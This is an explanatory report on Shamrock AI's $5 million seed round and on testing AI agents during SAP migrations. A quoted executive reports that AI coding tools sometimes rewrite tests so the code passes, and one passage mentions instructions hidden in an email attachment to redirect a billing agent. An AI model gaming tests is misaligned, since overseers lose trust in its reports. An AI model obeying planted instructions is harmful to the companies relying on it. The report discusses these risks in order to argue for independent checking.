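# Shamrock AI's $5 million seed round and its plan to check AI agents in large companies

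## The October 2026 funding round and the company behind it

Shamrock AI is an Indian software company that tests and validates the business systems of very large companies. Sarat Addanki, Michael (Mick) Gallagher and Anuraag Nallapati founded it in 2026, and that October it raised $5 million from two venture capital firms, Endiya Partners and Capria Ventures. The company argues that large companies will not hand important work to AI agents until somebody has checked that the agents do it properly, and says its platform can do the checking.

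An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using software tools, with little or no human help. A chatbot can answer a question about an overdue invoice, while an agent might look up the invoice, compare it with the delivery record and pay the supplier. An agent's mistake may therefore send money to the wrong firm, not just produce a wrong answer. AI assurance is the work of measuring, testing and reporting whether an AI system does what it should, so that others can justifiably rely on it.

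Shamrock AI has started with companies' migrations from SAP's older business software to its current system, according to Bipsiq's *Shamrock AI Raises $5 Million in Seed Funding Led by Endiya Partners* (2026), a short article on a funding-news site. SAP, a German company, is one of the biggest suppliers of enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which runs a company's orders, stock, purchasing, production and accounts on shared data. Much of the important work in a large company runs through this software. The warehouse ships from the same order record that the accounts department bills from, so one wrong price or setting can spread a long way before anyone notices. Moving from the older system, SAP ECC, to the current one, SAP S/4HANA, means carrying over years of records and company-specific settings, then checking whether everything still works. SAP's customers face a 2027 deadline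 for the move, which Stokes (2026), writing for the software-testing company Tricentis, described in May as still weighing on them.

### The round

Two other press reports appeared on the same day, 15 October. The fullest is Business Standard's *Shamrock AI raises $5 million in seed round led by Endiya Partners* (2026), which draws on an interview with Nallapati, the company's head of product and strategy. VCCircle's *Shamrock AI, AdGraam, Formial Labs, three others bag early-stage cheques* (2026) covers the deal in a few paragraphs of a round-up of six young companies. All three reports give the same amount and name Endiya as lead investor and Capria as the other participant. Business Standard and VCCircle describe the use of the money in almost the same words, so both probably worked from one press release, which would make the agreement weaker confirmation than three independent reports.

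A seed round is an early sale of shares in a young company, usually to pay for building the product and finding the first customers. Shamrock AI's seed round was also its first institutional round, meaning no professional investment fund had put money into the company before. It has not been reported whether the founders or their friends had invested earlier.

Nallapati told Business Standard that the money would go mainly to "hiring and maturing the product", then to sales and marketing. These priorities make sense for a company less than a year old, and they suggest that the product still needs a fair amount of work, though customers reportedly use it already.

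By the standards of Indian seed rounds $5 million is respectable. In the same round-up VCCircle lists a seed round of $6.6 million for Parallel Loop, which sells AI software for running mid-sized and large companies, and one of $320,000 for AdGraam, an advertising start-up. The sum looks smaller beside what investors have given companies with neighbouring products:

- JetStream maps what AI agents are doing inside a company and flags any that stray from their purpose. It raised $34 million in seed money alone, as Fortune (2026) reported in March.
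- Axiamatic sells software for steering large change projects, ERP projects among them, which puts it close to Shamrock AI's first market. It came out of secrecy with $54 million from Greylock Partners and Bessemer Venture Partners, more than ten times Shamrock AI's round, according to Fortune (2026).
- Geordie AI, a London company, sells security and governance software for AI agents. It began with a seed round of $6.5 million in September 2025.

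Geordie is the closest match in size. By May 2026 it had raised another $30 million at a valuation of about $180 million, which Fortune (2026) calculated from British company filings. A modest seed round therefore need not hold back a company in this field, but Shamrock AI will have to show results sooner than rivals with six or ten times as much money.

### The company

Shamrock AI has its headquarters in Shillong, the capital of the hill state of Meghalaya in north-east India, and offices in Hyderabad and San Francisco. Shillong is an unusual base for a company selling to American corporations, and none of the reports explains the choice. Nallapati told Business Standard that customer-facing staff will work in the United States and core product development will happen in India, where the company expects to have 70 to 80 per cent of its workforce.

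VCCircle and Bipsiq name all three founders, but only Nallapati's job title appears anywhere, so it is unclear who is chief executive. Searches by name found no account of what any of them did before 2026, no company website, and no statement about the deal on Endiya's or Capria's own site. Such pages may well exist, since search indexes lag behind companies this new. The founders' backgrounds matter because seed investors bet largely on people. Anyone weighing the company's chances would want to know whether one of the three has run an SAP migration or sold software to a company as large as those they are targeting.

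Business Standard states that Shamrock AI serves "multiple Fortune 500 customers", including a Fortune 100 maker of AI hardware and a Fortune 100 healthcare company. (The Fortune 500 is *Fortune* magazine's yearly ranking of the largest American companies by revenue, and the Fortune 100 is its top hundred.) Bipsiq writes that the company "reports" serving them, which is the better wording because no customer has spoken publicly.

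If the claim to be serving large corporations is true, the company found these customers quickly. A company founded in 2026 was at most nine and a half months old when the reports came out, and large corporations often take months to approve a new supplier. The founders may have brought the relationships from earlier jobs, or worked for these customers before they set up the company. "Serving" may also include unpaid trials. No published information shows which explanation is correct.

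Bipsiq suggests that customers use the platform to check business data and processes, but no report describes a customer using it to supervise AI agents that are already running parts of a business.

The company's name for its product, "agentic assurance", has the same double meaning. It can mean checking AI agents or using AI agents to check other software, and Bipsiq's description covers both. Buyers will also hear the term from at least one other seller. A week after the funding news, CRMIT Solutions, a Bengaluru company, launched an "Agentic Assurance Model", a five-layer framework for judging whether AI agents are ready for real business processes. The announcement, Business Standard's *CRMIT Introduces Agentic Assurance Model to Help Enterprises Build Trust* (2026), is an advertorial, so it is evidence of little beyond how CRMIT wants to sell itself.

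Nallapati listed high-tech manufacturing, retail, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, oil and gas, banking and finance, and fashion as the industries Shamrock will sell to next. These industries all have very large firms with complicated business systems, and Nallapati said he plans to begin with the largest companies in each. He told Business Standard that Shamrock is aiming for about 15 customers by the end of 2027, with contracts that typically start at around $200,000 a year.

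The reports differ on where the company plans to expand. Nallapati told Business Standard that its priorities are the United States, then Europe, then Asia-Pacific. VCCircle and Bipsiq report that it plans to expand in the Middle East, and neither mentions Europe. Both plans could be real, since a company may enter a low-priority region to serve one willing customer. But a founder's direct answer is better evidence of the company's priorities than an unattributed line in a funding notice.

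### The investors

Endiya Partners is a venture capital firm in Hyderabad that launched its first fund in 2016. In *Endiya's Beginnings*, the firm describes its purpose as backing a third wave of Indian entrepreneurship, made up of companies that build products on their own intellectual property. The earlier waves were service companies and consumer internet businesses. Endiya wants to be the first institutional investor in each company it backs. Shamrock AI, which has its engineers in India and its customers abroad, fits that description well.

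Anvesh Ramineni, the Endiya partner who spoke for the deal, told Business Standard that the hard part of AI in large companies is making the systems "accountable and independently validated". He joined Endiya in July 2025, according to The Org's *Anvesh Ramineni*. Before that, he spent more than six years at MassMutual Ventures, where he co-led a fund for Asia and Europe with $450 million under management, according to Venture Intelligence's *Endiya Partners appoints Anvesh Ramineni as Venture Partner*. His earlier board seats include Testsigma, which sells automated software testing. His experience with a related business lends the deal some credibility, given how little else about the product is public.

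Endiya's money for Shamrock AI most likely comes from its third fund, though no report confirms this. F4 Fund's *Endiya Partners*, an investor profile last updated in September 2026, puts that fund at roughly $100 million and describes it as actively investing. One of the fund's backers is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank owned by governments, which approved up to $10 million in August 2024. According to AIIB's *Project Summary Information* (2024), it backed the fund because Indian founders struggle to find reliable institutional money between their first cheques from wealthy individuals (angel investors) and a Series A round. Shamrock AI's round falls in that gap. AIIB's approval was not a judgment on Shamrock AI, because it came two years before the deal and the bank leaves the choice of companies to the fund's manager, within agreed guidelines.

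By its own account, Endiya's record looks good. SMEStreet's *Endiya Partners Achieve Top Performance in Seed Investing* (2025), which reads like a press release, reports that the first fund, of ₹175 crore (1.75 billion rupees), had reached 4.0 times its invested capital. This multiple is the cash a fund has received plus the estimated value of the shares it still holds, divided by the amount it invested, so 4.0 does not mean that the fund has paid out four rupees for each one put in. Over the nine years from 2016, it equals a return of about 17 per cent a year if the fund invested all the money at the start, and more if it invested over several years, as is usual.

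Endiya had turned some of the gain into cash by then. It had sold part of its stake in Darwinbox, which makes personnel software, and larger companies had bought two other firms in its portfolio. According to F4 Fund, its first exit through the stock market came only in May 2026, when the digital lender Kissht listed. Endiya co-founder Sateesh Andra told Inc42 that he expected only 15 to 20 per cent of the firm's companies to go public. Most of its exits come from selling shares to other investors or from a larger company buying the start-up. If Shamrock AI succeeds, Endiya is more likely to exit in one of those ways than through a listing.

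Seattle-based Capria Ventures invests in what it calls the Global South. ImpactAlpha's *Capria scores backing from Gates Ventures and others* records a first fund of $57 million, closed in 2020, and a second with a target of $100 million. Capria announced the second fund, with an added focus on generative AI and climate technology, in a press release carried by NextBillion. Its current thesis, according to F4 Fund's *Capria Ventures*, is that applied AI will help underserved consumers and small businesses in India, Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. Shamrock AI serves a Fortune 100 hardware maker, so it suits Capria almost entirely because of where its engineers work.

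How the two firms divided the $5 million is unknown. Endiya Partners' *Investing in India’s Best Product Startups* gives a first cheque of up to $2 million, and F4 Fund lists Capria's cheques at $500,000 to $2 million. Two cheques at those limits make $4 million, so either one firm wrote a larger cheque than usual or unnamed investors put in the rest. If that firm was Endiya, the investment was large by its standards. Inc42 puts Endiya's usual total for one company at ₹40–50 crore over several rounds. That is about $4.2 million to $5.3 million at the October exchange rate, roughly the size of this entire round.

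### What nobody has published

The valuation is also unreported, so the share of the company that the $5 million bought is unknown. If the investors took a fifth, which would be ordinary for a seed round, Shamrock AI would be worth $25 million including the new money, but that is a guess. No report gives revenue or headcount, and without a headcount, the plan to keep 70 to 80 per cent of staff in India could describe a team of ten or a hundred.

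The customers' names would be more useful than any of these figures, because readers could ask those customers what they bought and whether it worked. Test results showing how many faults the platform found in a real migration, how many it missed, and how often it raised a false alarm would be the most useful, but neither the company nor its investors have released any.

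## Why Shamrock AI says agents need a separate checking layer, and how it would work

Without test results, Shamrock AI's case depends for now on an argument. Nallapati told Business Standard the core of it, which is that a company cannot let agents run a critical process until its own experts in that process trust the agents to do the job properly, especially when billions of dollars in revenue depend on it.

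He presumably means people like the billing manager of a large manufacturer. She knows which customers have special terms and what a correct invoice looks like, and much of this may not be in any manual. If an agent takes over the billing and gets it wrong, she will have to explain why. A sensible company would want her agreement before switching the agent on.

Ramineni, the Endiya partner, also calls for independent validation. He did not explain "independent", but it usually means that whoever tests a system did not build it. He calls Shamrock AI's product a "business assurance layer". A layer here is software that sits on top of a company's existing systems, reads their data and checks what they do.

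Put together, the argument looks like this:

1. Agents could be most valuable to a large company in its critical processes, such as billing and purchasing, where mistakes also cost the most.
2. The company will not hand over such a process until the people who run it trust the agent.
3. Those people need evidence that the agent does the work properly in their own company's systems.
4. The evidence has to come from someone other than the agent's supplier.
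5. Gathering it takes a detailed map of how the company's processes, systems, data and settings fit together.
6. Large companies therefore need a separate product that builds the map and does the checking.

Nallapati stated the premise about trust, and Ramineni stated the one about independence. The need for a map comes from Bipsiq's description of the product. Neither man stated the remaining premises, but the conclusion does not follow without them.

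One weakness is that experts' trust in an agent may not match how well it has been validated. The billing manager may trust an agent because its dashboard has shown green for six months, although nobody has tried it on an unusual order. She may also keep distrusting an agent that has passed every test. Shamrock AI needs tests that change the experts' minds and are good enough to justify the change.

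Other sellers make the same point about independence. According to Fortune, Geordie AI tells corporate security teams that they need a view of their agents' activity from a source other than the agents' vendors. Shamrock and Geordie would both profit if buyers agreed, so the overlap shows little beyond a shared sales argument.

### Two meanings of "agentic assurance"

VCCircle describes Shamrock AI's product as a platform that helps companies deploy AI agents reliably in critical business processes, which implies that the platform tests the agents. In the S/4HANA migrations where the company has started, AI agents do the testing instead. The software they test need not contain any AI, since an ERP system mostly applies fixed rules to the data it receives.

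Microsoft has used AI to test its own systems during such a move. One of the first big jobs for its in-house testing platform was a system that handles customs and invoices for cross-border goods, which had to move from ECC to S/4HANA before a December 2025 deadline. Microsoft had been spending about $500,000 a year to maintain testing tools from outside suppliers, and more than 40 service lines were competing for 80 licences. The platform could help with this shortage of testing capacity whether or not anyone at Microsoft would trust an AI agent to issue the invoices.

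Similarly, Shamrock AI's migration product could sell well even if Nallapati is wrong about trust, so good migration sales would be only weak evidence that he is right.

CRMIT, the Bengaluru company with the "Agentic Assurance Model", uses the phrase only for checking agents. Its announcement in Business Standard sets out five things to examine:

- whether the agent acts as intended and can explain its decisions
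- how reliably it works across connected systems and handovers
- whether it stays reliable and affordable at scale
- how customers and employees find dealing with it
- whether it keeps meeting its targets once it is in use

CRMIT's example is a public-sector agent that sorted citizens' enquiries and drafted replies, and it did not involve an ERP migration. The company also says it wants to build trust into the way agents are designed and deployed, which ties checking closely to development, whereas Ramineni wants to keep the two separate. Since such different products are all called "agentic assurance", a buyer should ask any seller exactly what its product tests and who built the system being tested.

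### What a migration changes

A company that moves from SAP ECC to the newer SAP S/4HANA cannot just copy its data across, because SAP has rearranged some of the most important records.

For example, ECC keeps separate records for customers and suppliers, even when one firm is both. S/4HANA replaces them with a single kind of record, the business partner. SAP (2018), in a post by the team that developed it, describes the business partner as the single point of entry for maintaining customer and supplier data. According to *What is the Simplification List?*, a guide by the SAP consultancy Gambit, a process called Customer Vendor Integration merges the old records during the migration and keeps the data synchronised afterwards.

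Moving to S/4HANA also changes how a company's accounts are stored. Companies keep financial accounts for investors and tax authorities, and management accounts that show managers what each product or department costs. S/4HANA puts both into one table, the Universal Journal, as SAP Press explains. It calculates the balance sheet from the individual entries in that table, whereas the older software stored balances separately. If an old balance didn't match the entries behind it, the move may expose the discrepancy.

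SAP calls such changes "simplifications" and lists them in a catalog. *Using the Simplification Item Catalog* tells existing customers to review the items for every area they use, identify the ones that require action and add that work to the project plan. The item on business partners refers to a separate note, which SAP says contains everything a customer needs to check about them when converting a system.

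Gambit adds that some familiar transactions and their underlying tables also change. An automated test that clicks through an old screen will fail once the screen is gone, even if the business process still works.

SAP's catalog covers only the changes that SAP made. A product like Shamrock AI's would itself have to find the discounts, payment terms and approval rules that each customer has built up over twenty years, and work out which of them a particular migration will disrupt.

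### How the platform would have to work

Shamrock AI has not publicly explained its method. The only description comes from Bipsiq, a weak source, which mentions an "Enterprise Business Knowledge Graph" that connects processes, software, data and settings, and gives AI agents the context to run tests and check data. But any product of this kind must follow roughly the same steps, and several competitors have disclosed more about how theirs work.

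The work starts with the map, a knowledge graph that stores facts as things and named links between them, such as "this discount applies to this customer" or "this invoice uses this tax rate". In a scholarly introduction to the subject, Chaudhri describes knowledge graphs as a way to integrate information from several sources and as an input that can improve an AI system's predictions. Both uses matter here because the facts about one sale may be spread across the ERP system, a warehouse program and a separate tax calculator, and an agent that writes tests needs all of them. The graph can also hold rules about its links. If every discount must belong to an active customer, a discount without one is a likely fault.

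Filling the graph is probably the hardest part. Software can read tables and settings, but it cannot always work out the reasons for them. A setting that gives one hospital 60 days to pay may be a contract term, or it may be left over from a deal that ended in 2014. The billing manager knows which, so filling the graph still takes some of her time. SAP has its own knowledge graph, but the same question would arise there.

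Next, the platform has to work out what a change affects, because nobody can test everything. In a company with 50 customer groups, 20 product groups, 10 tax regions and 4 kinds of discount, a simple sale can take 40,000 forms, not counting returns or foreign currencies. With a graph, the tester starts from whatever has changed and follows the links. A new customer record leads to that customer's discounts, credit limit and invoices, which need testing, but not to the weight of a product, which can wait. The danger is that the platform will not test a connection that nobody recorded.

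Panaya, an established seller of ERP testing software, offers something similar. Its AI agents analyse the risk of a change, help test it and resolve problems before they reach the live system, according to an announcement in ERP News. Panaya says testing is a bottleneck in S/4HANA projects partly because knowledge is fragmented and expertise is shrinking.

The platform then generates tests. Many will be regression tests, which repeat an earlier test after a change to see whether the change broke anything. In a migration, a tester can run last year's real orders through the old and new systems and compare the invoices.

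AI can also write new tests. Tricentis lets a user type a description of a business process and turns it into an automated test, as Computer Weekly's *Tricentis delivers agentic AI Testing for SAP Business Transformation* reports. The company says business users can now decide which tests to run and how to structure them, which once required deep knowledge of SAP. But a test built from a description may miss anything the user forgets to mention, such as discounts. The platform could use a good knowledge graph to find that a customer has a discount and add it to the test.

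The next step is data reconciliation, which means comparing records in the old and new systems to find what the move lost or changed. The simplest method is to count the records, but the total can change legitimately if the migration combines some of them. Suppose a company has 10,000 customer records and 3,000 supplier records, and 400 firms appear in both lists. If the project gives each firm one business partner record, the company should end up with 12,600. A tester who expected 13,000 would report 400 missing records after a perfect migration, while one told only to expect "fewer" might overlook a real loss.

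The migration company SNP argues that the data run itself is a small part of a typical SAP project but demands the highest precision and auditability. The claim appears in LiveNews.co.nz's *SNP introduces Kyano Lorna to redefine enterprise data transformation* (2026), a press release for an AI product that helps with the work around the run, including troubleshooting during trial migrations. Auditability matters because someone may ask a year later why a record changed, and an auditor will not accept "the AI decided" as an answer.

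The links between systems need their own tests. An order can look correct in S/4HANA but never leave the warehouse because the warehouse program is searching for the hospital under its old customer number. Testing each program separately will not find this error, so someone has to send an order through all of them.

Finally, the platform reports what it found. A useful report would give the expected result, the actual result and the point where they diverged, with the most expensive faults first. Some products also repair faults; Panaya's agents, for example, "fix" as well as test. That saves time, but each repair is another change that needs its own check, preferably by something other than the agent that made it.

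### A lost discount

An invented example shows what the different tests can catch. Real SAP pricing is more complicated, but the arithmetic is the same.

A hospital orders 100 boxes of gloves at $50 a box, with a 5 per cent discount and 8 per cent tax. The gloves cost $5,000 before the discount and $4,750 after it. Tax adds $380, so the correct invoice total is $5,130.

Suppose the discount gets lost in the move to S/4HANA. The hospital then pays the full $5,000 plus $400 in tax, for a total of $5,400. It has overpaid by $270, of which $250 is price and $20 is tax.

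The books are wrong, but they pass all the obvious checks. The new system has one order, as the old one did, and the hospital is still on the customer list. The ledger balances because the $5,400 the hospital owes equals $5,000 of revenue plus $400 of tax.

To find the fault, a tester has to follow the graph from the customer to the discount, from the discount to the invoice, and from the invoice to the ledger. It also matters how the discount got lost. The record may have vanished. Or it may have survived but ended up under the wrong customer, which is a plausible accident in a project that merges customer records. Some tests catch one of these faults and miss the other:

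| Test | Discount record has vanished | Discount record sits under the wrong customer |
|---|---|---|
| Count the orders | Misses the fault | Misses the fault |
| Check that the ledger balances | Misses the fault | Misses the fault |
| Count the discount records | Catches it | Misses the fault |
| Compare each customer's discounts in the old and new systems | Catches it | Catches it |
| Rerun the hospital's order and compare the invoices | Catches it | Catches it |
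| Compare revenue from the same orders in both ledgers | Catches it | Catches it |

The last three tests differ in what they can find. Comparing each customer's discounts takes little work and covers everyone, but it would miss a discount that is on file but no longer applied because a setting changed. Rerunning the order would catch that too, but only if somebody chose an order from an affected customer. Comparing revenue shows that $250 too much has come in, but not why. With the graph, the tester can trace the $250 back to the invoice, see that the discount line is missing, and then check the customer's record. That should be much faster than searching the whole system.

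If the fault affected 2,000 such orders a month, the overcharge would come to $540,000. Customers would complain, but if the move had lost a surcharge instead, the company would have billed too little and might have done so for years.

Failed rollouts can do far more damage than this. In February 2018 the cosmetics company Revlon introduced a new SAP-based system at its factory in Oxford, North Carolina, and then struggled to make and ship enough goods to fill its orders. Revlon told investors that the disruption cost it about $64 million in net sales that year. It also reported a material weakness in its internal controls, meaning a gap serious enough that a large error in its accounts might go unnoticed. It is unclear whether better testing would have prevented the disruption, because rollouts also fail when staff lack training or managers go live too early.

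### From testing software to checking agents

Suppose the migration is over and the company wants an AI agent to handle billing disputes. The hospital writes that its invoice should have been $5,130. The agent looks up the contract, finds the discount and issues a credit of $270.

Much of the migration work would help to test this agent. The tester already has a map showing how the discount leads to the invoice. The expected result stays the same, because $5,130 is the right amount whether a clerk, a program or an agent calculates it. The company also has test data, since it can run thousands of old orders through a copy of the system and see what the agent does with them. All this takes a long time to build and takes up experts' time, so a company that has done it for a migration has a head start.

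But a migration tester can get the right answer to most questions from the old system. If the old system charged $5,130 for years and nobody objected, the new one should charge the same. Someone testing an agent on billing disputes has no such reference. The closest substitute is clerks' past decisions, but clerks disagree with one another and make mistakes.

Agents may also be less consistent than ERP systems. Given the same order and settings, an ERP system should produce the same invoice every time, so a tester can learn a lot from one successful run. An agent may treat the same email differently on two occasions. Suppose it handles a certain kind of dispute correctly 99 per cent of the time, and each run is independent. The chance that 20 test runs show no mistakes is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent. The tester would need about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing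 even one mistake. In a month with 10,000 disputes, the agent would get about 100 wrong.

The tester also has to check how the agent reached its result. The agent might issue the correct $270 credit after opening another hospital's contract, or without the approval that company rules require for credits above $200. A test that checks only the final amount would pass the agent in both cases. testRigor argues that traditional ERP tests are not enough for AI agents, and that companies must also test an agent's reasoning, its compliance with rules and the limits on what it may do alone. testRigor sells automated testing, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the example of the hospital's credit supports it.

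Unlike an ERP system, which receives orders in a fixed format, an agent reads whatever people email it. A customer might claim a discount that nobody promised, or hide an instruction to the agent in an attachment. Old orders contain nothing like this, so the tester would have to invent such cases.

A company also has to keep monitoring an agent after testing and launching it, because the agent can change when its supplier updates the underlying AI model. According to Fortune, JetStream's product does this with live graphs that show which agents are running, which models, data and tools they use, and who or what is behind each action. These graphs record what agents do, while the graph that Bipsiq describes records how the parts of a business are connected. To check the hospital's $270 credit, a company would need the business graph to establish that the amount was right and the activity graph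 to establish that the agent had obtained it properly. Bipsiq lists processes, software systems, data and configurations among the things Shamrock AI's graph connects, but not the actions of agents.

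## Two rival views on who should do the checking

SAP is the obvious company to check agents that work in its software, because it wrote the software, knows how the records fit together and can watch what each agent does. One view of AI assurance is that the checks therefore belong inside the business software, and SAP has spent much of 2026 building products on that idea. The opposing view is that a check has little value if the checker has a stake in the sale. Shamrock AI fits neither view neatly because it is separate from SAP but has a product to sell.

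### SAP's case

In *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*, Tredger (2026) quotes Florian Kunzke, SAP's global director of AI strategy, as wanting governance tools "as close as possible to the applications being used". This makes practical sense because an application that holds an invoice, for example, can stop an agent's mistake before it takes effect, while an outside checker may only detect it afterwards.

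SAP's agents get their knowledge of a business from the SAP Knowledge Graph, which SAP (2026) described in May as a structured map of the entities, processes and relationships in a customer's SAP systems. Shimmin (2026) says in *Precision Over Prose* that the graph has 7.3 million data fields, which are single slots in a record, such as a customer's payment terms. He argues that an agent needs these relationships to know, for example, that changing a parts list at a German factory affects tax and deliveries. Shimmin works for Futurum, a research firm that discloses business ties with companies it covers.

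*From Intent to Action With Joule Work & Knowledge Graph*, an SAP presentation (Luo and Dessai, 2026), gives a simpler example. A user asks whether she has any open purchase orders. Without the knowledge graph, the assistant offers to open the purchase order app. With it, the assistant finds five open orders and lists them.

The 7.3 million figure measures how much the map covers, but not how well it describes any one company. Most of those fields are presumably SAP's own, which it can map once for all customers, whereas a hospital's 5 per cent discount exists in only one customer's system. In October SAP (2026) announced that the graph "will incorporate" more data unique to each customer, from SAP and non-SAP sources, so this addition was still planned at the time.

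SAP also sells the agents. In May it announced more than 200, coordinated by over 50 assistants under the Joule brand. Luo and Dessai's slides include a billing correction agent and agents for disputes, so SAP's own product could well answer the hospital's complaint about its invoice.

To control these agents, SAP offers a hub where customers can list and document every agent they use, including other companies' agents, and a gateway that outside agents must pass through to reach Joule agents. *SAP advances its autonomous enterprise push with smarter, governed Joule agents* (Dotson, 2026) quotes SAP's Ted Way as saying, "Open protocols need governed doors." For sensitive work, Way recommends that the agent trigger a workflow that runs the same steps in the same order every time.

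Such controls limit what an agent may do but don't establish that it did the right thing. If the agent refunds the hospital $250 but omits the $20 of tax, the refund is wrong even though the agent had permission to issue the credit, it opened the right contract, and the log is complete. Only a test that compares the refund with the correct figure of $270 will reveal the error.

### Testing with SAP's own tools

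SAP offers seven AI assistants for migrations, including one for data, one for configuration and one for testing. A system analysis assistant analyses the customer's old system and passes its findings to the other six. In its June FAQ, SAP (2026) describes cutting migration effort by at least 35 per cent as a target, but its May press release had already said that the tools "can reduce" effort by more than that. Bain's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026) cites a higher SAP figure of about half, and adds that clients keep asking how they would achieve the savings in practice. None of these figures comes with results from a completed migration.

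The first release supports moves from SAP ECC to SAP Cloud ERP Private, the privately hosted cloud version of S/4HANA. Customers who plan to run S/4HANA in their own data centres would have to wait or look elsewhere, which gives Shamrock AI some chance to win their business.

Much of the testing falls to Tricentis, a separate company whose product SAP sells as SAP Enterprise Continuous Testing. Stokes (2026), in *SAP's Agent-led toolchain, explained*, describes how it fits in:

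1. The customer models a business process in Signavio, SAP's process-design tool.
2. The model passes to SAP Cloud ALM, which manages the project. There the team plans tests and ties each one to a particular process.
3. Tricentis's software generates complete test cases from plain-language descriptions.
4. The team adds variants to cover the different situations the process may meet.
5. The tests go back to Cloud ALM, which tracks the results and helps the team judge whether the release is ready.

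A related Tricentis product uses an AI agent to generate tests. In *SAP testing is broken. Agentic AI is how we fix it*, Stokes (2026) gives the example of telling an agent to log in, create a sales order and then create an outbound delivery. The agent opens the screens, fills in the items, checks the statuses and triggers the delivery. Stokes reports that early adopters cut the average time to create a test from 40 minutes to 5. This figure comes from the vendor and doesn't measure how many faults the tests catch.

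PerfecTwin, made by the South Korean IT company LG CNS, starts from real past transactions instead. According to the product's listing on SAP's website, a tester enters a process code and a date range, and the software turns the matching transactions in the SAP system into tests. The tests run directly against the back end, the part of the system that does the calculations, so a redesigned screen doesn't break them. The tester can trace a failure to a business step and a log entry.

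In the case of the lost discount, the tester might choose to replay last March's billing. The replay would price the hospital's glove order at $5,400 instead of $5,130, even if everyone on the project had forgotten the discount. But it would not test a kind of order that nobody placed in March. A replay also can't show which changes the company wanted. If the company had decided to end the hospital's discount, $5,400 would be correct.

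Tricentis's approach has roughly the opposite strengths, because a tester can describe a situation that has never occurred but may forget an everyday one. A careful company would want both kinds of test, and can get both through SAP.

### Why the owner of the system starts ahead

Any outside checker needs access to the customer's SAP system, and SAP largely sets the terms. Programs usually exchange data through application programming interfaces (APIs). In April SAP (2026) published a policy that forbids using its APIs with AI systems that plan, select or execute sequences of calls, except through routes that SAP endorses. The same clause restricts large-scale data extraction. Both rules matter for Shamrock AI's product, which according to Bipsiq uses agents to run tests and check data.

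SAP has a reasonable defence. According to *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), a report by the SAP user group ASUG, SAP lead software architect Christof Momm explained that agents lacking context often work by trial and error, which multiplies their calls, and that SAP has had to slow some customers' traffic to protect others. SAP (2026) also says customers can use any third-party AI platform that connects through an endorsed route. As of July, SAP had banned only one interface outright, and it promised to talk to customers before enforcing anything else.

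SAP's new API policy makes Shamrock AI's product harder to sell, though it does not shut the company out. SAP will not assess whether other vendors' products comply, so each customer has to ask the vendor, and Shamrock AI, founded this year, has no track record to point to. DSAG's *New SAP API Policy*, a statement from the German-speaking SAP user group, warns that partners' add-on products often rely on undocumented interfaces. If Shamrock AI's platform does too, it may need rebuilding. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) urges chief information officers to push back and warns of a "pricing cliff" in 2027.

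The route a checker takes into SAP's systems also affects how useful its check is. SAP prefers outside agents to send their requests to its own Joule agents, which know the context. That suits ordinary work but is a poor way to check a Joule agent, because the checker would be relying on Joule's own account. SAP's other main route, the MCP Gateway, turns a customer's existing APIs into tools that an outside agent can call. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to data and software. The gateway should give a checker more direct access to the records. Customers can also run their own MCP servers, but they take on the security risk.

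Permissions are another hurdle. The MCP Gateway gives each agent its own credentials, limited to the tools it needs. But a checker needs broader read access, because the cause of a wrong invoice could be in the contract, the customer record or the tax settings. The customer's security team has to approve all that access for a new supplier, then repeat the process for every system outside SAP.

SAP's biggest advantage may be in sales. Customers who already have Enterprise Continuous Testing can pay for AI-generated tests with "AI units" from their existing SAP agreement, without signing a new contract. SAP has also set up a €100 million fund for partners who help customers deploy its assistants and agents. Tricentis has more than 3,000 customers by its own count (Tricentis, 2026). Shamrock AI will have to persuade each company's purchasing department separately.

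Stokes used Shamrock AI's slogan, "business assurance layer", for Tricentis in June, four months before Ramineni used it for Shamrock AI's product.

### What a separate company can say in reply

Shamrock AI can answer that a large firm's processes run through systems from many suppliers, so a check that covers only SAP would miss faults in the links between those systems.

This is true, but competitors already cover those other systems. On its product page, SAP says Enterprise Continuous Testing tests both SAP and third-party software. Tricentis covers more than 160 enterprise applications and technologies, according to its *End to end testing*. Another Tricentis tool looks for the points where SAP connects to other systems and warns when an update puts one at risk.

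A tool can support an application without capturing how a customer uses it. It may be able to operate both SAP and a warehouse program, for example, but have no record that the hospital has a different customer number in each. If Shamrock AI's graph records such links better than its rivals' products do, that would be a real advantage, but the company has not yet published a comparison.

The conflict-of-interest argument is stronger. If SAP finds a serious fault in its own billing agent, it has to repair the fault and perhaps delay a sale. SAP won't want to damage its reputation by shipping a bad agent, but it has an incentive to count a borderline test result as a pass.

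Even an honest supplier can miss its own mistakes if it builds and tests from the same information. In SAP's system, one assistant's analysis feeds configuration, data cleansing and test generation, which SAP presents as a strength because it keeps everything consistent. But if that analysis overlooks the hospital's discount, the configuration will leave it out, the tests won't cover it, and the project will pass. A separate checker would catch the omission only if it learned about the discount from another source, such as the contract or an old invoice. If Shamrock AI fills its graph mainly by reading SAP's settings, it could miss the discount too.

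Ryan Yackel, a senior vice-president at Tricentis, told Computer Weekly about a cruder version of the problem, in which AI used to develop software sometimes rewrites the test so that the code passes. This is harder when separate parties control the code and the test.

But Tricentis is also a separate company, and Computer Weekly reports that it tests AI agents as well as using them as testers. It depends on SAP as a sales channel, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with SAP, but it is not checking its own product when it tests a Joule agent. Customers who do not want SAP to check itself can already go to Tricentis, so Shamrock AI has to be visibly more independent or better at finding faults.

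### What counts as a third party

Neither company, at least in its usual role, would satisfy advocates of outside assurance. The standards bodies that write the rules for inspection and certification distinguish three kinds of check. In a first-party check, the supplier checks its own product. In a second-party check, the buyer or user checks it, or hires someone to do so. In a third-party check, the checker is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user.

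Where Shamrock AI falls depends on the job:

| What Shamrock AI does | Kind of check |
|---|---|
| Tests a supplier's billing agent for a customer that is thinking of using it | Second-party |
| Licenses its platform to a customer, whose staff test an agent they built themselves | First-party, with Shamrock AI supplying the tool |
| Repairs or configures the agent, then tests it | First-party for the parts it changed |
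| Assesses an agent under published rules, with no role in building, selling or using it | Third-party |

What is known of Shamrock AI's business fits the first two rows best. Large companies pay it to help with their own systems, so most of its checks are second-party at best. That may be enough for the billing manager, who wants to know whether the agent works and has no reason to worry about a checker that works for her company.

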